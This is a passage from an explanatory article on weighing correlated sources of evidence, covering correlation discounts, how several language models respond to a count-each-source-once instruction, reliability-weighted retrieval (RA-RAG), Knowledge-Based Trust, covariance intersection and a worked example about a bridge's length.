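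The correlation discount does well at every level, but it requires knowing the correlation. Of the other rules, the majority has the smallest worst-case error, 14 points, so it is a sensible default when nobody knows how closely the reports depend on their source.

A discount can also be too heavy. Shao and colleagues tested a rule, adapted from a proposal for combining AI agents' answers, that counts each of the three reports as a fifth of a report, however correlated they are. Three exact copies count as 0.6 of a report, which is less than a single copy should count. The rule was off by 7 points for exact copies and by 20 points for reports with separate errors.

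### Telling models to count each source once

An AI system's designer might tell a language model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tried this on 2,976 questions from their model, with 744 at each level of correlation. The prompt gave the initial probability, the accuracy of the reports, their correlation and the source of each. One version also included an instruction to use only each source's earliest report.

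Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave the correct probability to within 0.001 on all but one or two questions. With it, both gave the same answer as the earliest-report rule on every question, even where that rule was wrong. The instruction raised the models' typical error from almost nothing to 21 points when the reports erred separately, but made no difference when the reports were exact copies.

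GPT-6 Luna hardly followed the instruction, but its answers improved. Without the instruction, it had often repeated the initial probability, as if the reports contained no information. On the 744 questions where the reports erred independently, the instruction reduced its typical error from 28 points to 25. Luna matched the rule's answer on 165 of these questions, but on only one of the 415 where that answer differed from the initial probability. At higher correlations between the reports' errors, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

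With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 matched the rule on 94% of questions. Without it, the model gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation between their errors. The instruction raised the model's typical error from 12 points to 21 when the reports erred independently, but reduced it from 18 to 3 when they were copies. It began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

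Following the rule and being accurate are different because an obedient model replaces its own errors with the rule's. The exchange helps only if the model's errors were larger. A model that follows the rule loosely can also do better than one that follows it exactly, if its departures tend towards the correct answer. The average squared error after the instruction has three parts:

error after the instruction = error of the rule + squared departures from the rule + cross term

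The cross term is negative when the departures tend towards the correct answer. When the reports erred separately, Luna's error was 0.0441 + 0.0341 − 0.0134 = 0.0648, down from 0.0789 without the instruction. Following the rule perfectly would have reduced it further, to 0.0441.

A milder instruction told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid giving those reports too much or too little weight. This instruction was safer because it never made any of the four models noticeably worse, but it helped less where they most needed help. For exact copies, it removed less than a tenth of Haiku's average squared error, while the count-once instruction removed almost all of it.

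The prompts contained information that a web search rarely supplies. In a smaller follow-up, Shao and colleagues described the correlation only in words and withheld some of the other numbers. Opus then matched the probability calculated from the full information on 319 of 998 questions, and Sol on 435. Both had matched it on all 998 when they had the numbers. Their other answers may still have been reasonable, since the models knew less, but a designer can't assume a model will weigh web pages as well as it weighed these reports. The designer could instead give the model questions with known answers, with and without the instruction, and compare the errors.

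The instruction also has to suit the evidence. In their grouping instruction to GPT-5.5, for example, Krishna and colleagues did not tell the model to ignore what a trial's later papers reported.

### Weighting sources by reliability

The rules so far treat all sources as equally reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, by Hwang, Park and colleagues (2025), describes RA-RAG, a system that gives more weight to sources with better records. It asks a language model to answer the question separately from each source's documents and then holds a weighted majority vote. Each source's answer gets a number of votes that depends on the source's estimated reliability, and the answer with the most votes wins. With *N* sources, a source that is right a share *p* of the time gets this weight:

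weight = *N* × *p* − 1

Among nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, one that is right 60% of the time gets 4.4, and one that is right 10% of the time gets −0.1. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, two of six sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. The two sources that gave 2018 had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and the one that gave 2017 had 0.89. The formula therefore gives 2017, the correct year, a total weight of 4.3, compared with 1.5 for 2018.

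RA-RAG estimates these reliabilities without knowing the correct answers. It starts by giving every source equal weight and has the sources vote on a set of test questions. A source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning answers. The system then recalculates the weights and repeats the vote until the weights settle. In tests with simulated sources of varying quality, it was consistently more accurate than ordinary retrieval or an unweighted vote.

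This procedure can fail badly if the sources copy one another. Suppose four careful sites are each right 90% of the time, six sites all copy one careless author who is right 60% of the time, and separate mistakes never match. The six copies are a majority, so their answer wins every question in the first vote, and the system rates them 100% reliable. Each careful site matches the winning answer only when it and the careless author are both right, which is 54% of the time. The copies then get a weight of 9 each and the careful sites 4.4 each, so the copies win the next vote by a larger margin, and repeating the procedure changes nothing.

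If the system had counted the six copies as one source, the correct answer would have won more than 99% of the votes, and the estimates would have been close to the true 90% and 60%. Cross-checking therefore needs sources whose errors are mostly separate, but the system is supposed to help readers manage without such sources. Hwang and colleagues described each simulated source only by how often it was right and how often it had an answer, so their experiments did not test copying.

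Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on claims by two politicians and posts by one social media account, checking them against results from Google News. The estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 based on fact-checks. The news results may have included some of those fact-checks, which would make the task easier. They say the method is harder to apply to specialised topics with few references.

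### A source's record and its publisher's reputation

A site's other claims can also show how reliable it is. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) extracted 2.8 billion facts from web pages and estimated how often 5.6 million websites were right. A site that gives the wrong length for other bridges deserves less trust about this one, even if nobody else has published its length.

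Their accuracy scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by estimated accuracy. The researchers inspected 100 sites with very high accuracy scores and judged 85 trustworthy, but only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. So judging sites by their record can identify good sources that a ranking by links would miss.

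The method is circular in a similar way to RA-RAG. It rates a site by how accurate its facts seem, and judges those facts by the reliability of the sites that give them. The formula treats sites as independent, and Dong and colleagues note that nobody had yet managed to detect copying across billions of pages. They could partly reduce the circularity by starting with site scores based on Freebase, a database of known facts. In one version of the method, this reduced the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.054. That comparison may overstate the improvement, because the facts used to test the method also came largely from Freebase.

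A site can also get a good score by stating easy facts. Of the 100 sites the researchers inspected, 12 failed because too many of their facts were trivial, such as a Hindi film site stating that its films were in Hindi. If ten sites copy everything from an accurate one, they all get its good score too, so a system that weights each site by its record still counts the same figure ten times.

Information about well-known publishers is easier to find. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CONFACT, a dataset of 611 claims for which Google returned both supporting and opposing pages. The researchers gave three language models background on the publishers from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets.

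Without this background, a majority vote among passages was right on about 80% of the claims. Calling every claim false would have done almost as well, since 486 of the 611 were false. When the models instead read all the passages and answered directly, adding the publisher's background raised their accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. Using credibility scores to choose which passages the models read lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Ge and colleagues explain that a credible outlet may not have the most relevant passage, and that excluding unreliable outlets can remove evidence a model needs to recognise a false claim.

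Checking a source's reputation also misses many errors. Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable only 30% of the sources that supplied misleading pages. For a minor bridge, a site's record on other bridges would probably be more useful than its owner's reputation, if the site has published enough lengths to check. A reader can't learn from either whether the site copied this particular length.

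### When nobody knows the dependence

Sometimes a reader has two estimates and no idea whether they share errors. Engineers have the same problem when robots exchange estimates of their positions, because one robot's estimate may already include information from another. In 1997 Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published a cautious method called covariance intersection. For two independent estimates with variances *v* and *u*, the usual method adds their precisions, 1/*v* and 1/*u*. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

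1/combined variance = *w*/*v* + (1 − *w*)/*u*

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of two estimates' precisions, so the combined estimate is never more certain than the better of the two. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, published in 2026, gives an example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Combining them would reduce the variance to 0.5 if they were independent, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. If two surveys of a bridge are each typically off by 3 metres, a cautious reader can average them but should still expect an error of about 3 metres.

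The method helps more when the estimates are accurate about different quantities. Suppose one survey is typically off by 1 metre for the bridge's length and 10 metres for its height, and another is typically off by 10 metres for the length and 1 metre for the height. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an estimate with a typical error of about 1.4 metres for both length and height.

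Its drawback, according to *State Estimation* (2026), is that it treats all the data as completely dependent and so can't use any independent information they contain. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) studies a less pessimistic version, which separates errors that may be shared from errors known to be independent. Suppose two surveyors each have a 3-metre error that may come from a shared reference point and a 4-metre error of their own. A cautious reader should expect their average to be off by 4.1 metres, as with two readings of the faded chart. If all the errors were independent, the figure would be 3.5 metres.

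For some decisions, the cautious course is to use only one source. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) considers someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources are correlated. With two possible states of the world and two actions, no strategy guarantees a better result than following the single best source.

In their example, a patient is equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 points to someone with Covid and −20 to someone with flu. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid cases and 50% of flu cases, and a fever in 50% of Covid cases and 90% of flu cases. However the symptoms are correlated, treating only patients who cough is worth an average of 8.5 points per patient, and treating only those without a fever is worth 6.5. No rule that combines the two symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5.

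Caution loses little here, because the best rule would be worth only 8.75 if the symptoms were independent given the disease. It would lose far more with a hundred independent surveys of a bridge, where following only the best one would discard nearly all the evidence. The result also depends on having only one decision to make. De Oliveira and colleagues show that doctors who can also choose whether to give a separate flu treatment should use the cough to decide about one treatment and the fever to decide about the other.

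### What strict rules cost

An agent that accepts a claim only if it has two independent origins can reject true claims. Often only one party could have observed something, such as the surveyor who measured a bridge or the journalist who interviewed a witness. Suppose the bridge is equally likely to be either of two lengths. If two independent travel sites, each right 60% of the time, give the same length, the probability that it is correct is 0.69. If a survey is right 90% of the time, the probability that its figure is correct is 0.90. The agent would accept the travel sites' figure and reject the survey's.

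Keeping only the earliest report from a common origin gives influence to whoever publishes first. If a news agency prints 412 metres and corrects it to 421 an hour later, the rule keeps the mistake. It also rewards sites for publishing before they have checked, or for putting a false date on a page. Keeping the latest report would give that influence to whoever edits last, and taking the majority among reports with the same origin would give it to whoever makes the most copies. An agent that can open the original document doesn't have to choose among these rules.

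The earliest page may also be hard for a model to use. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, four small models answered 80% of questions correctly from a single encyclopedia entry but only 53% from a single social media post, although a stronger model had found the answer in every document. An agent can therefore count pages with a common origin as one source and still read several of them.

Relying on a single source can also hide real disagreement. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (Li, Padman and Krishnan, 2026) compared the answers that 102 handbooks from 23 American transplant centres gave to patients' questions. One centre recommended exercise six weeks after a transplant, while another recommended waiting eight to twelve. An agent that reads one handbook may present that centre's policy as general medical advice. Taking the most common answer across centres would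 not help much either, because a patient usually needs to know what their own centre recommends and that others differ.

### Ten pages about the bridge

Suppose an agent finds ten pages about the bridge, and the length must be either 412 or 421 metres, with equal probability. The pages have three origins:

- Six pages copy a travel guide that gives 412 metres. The guide is right 60% of the time.
- Three pages report a figure from a blurred scan of the bridge operator's leaflet. The earliest gives 421 and the other two give 412. Each such page is right 70% of the time, and the correlation between them is 0.6.
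- One page is the original report of a survey, which measured 421 metres. Such surveys are right 90% of the time.

The first four rules in the table ignore the differences in reliability and treat every page as right 70% of the time.

| Rule | Probability of 412 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count every page | 0.99 | 412 |
| Count each origin's earliest page | 0.30 | 421 |
| Count each origin's majority once | 0.70 | 412 |
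| Discount by the correlation | 0.60 | 412 |
| Count every page, weighted by reliability | 0.75 | 412 |
| Count each origin's majority once, weighted by reliability | 0.28 | 421 |
| Use only the most reliable origin | 0.10 | 421 |

Counting every page makes the agent almost certain of 412, mainly because it counts the travel guide six times. Weighting the pages by reliability doesn't solve this, since six copies of a poor source still outweigh one good survey. The earliest-page rule gives 421, but partly by luck, because the first person to report the leaflet's figure read it differently from the other two.

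Given these assumptions, the probability of 412 is 0.28. The guide multiplies the odds of 412 by 1.5 and the leaflet pages multiply them by 7/3, while the survey divides them by 9. The agent should therefore answer 421, but with a probability of only 0.72. Using the survey alone would make it too confident, because the leaflet is evidence against the survey's figure.

The answer also depends on how reliable the survey is. The guide and the leaflet together give odds of 3.5 to 1 for 412, so the survey outweighs them only if it is right more than 78% of the time. If the leaflet's author took the length from the guide, the leaflet pages add nothing, and the survey has to be right just over 60% of the time.
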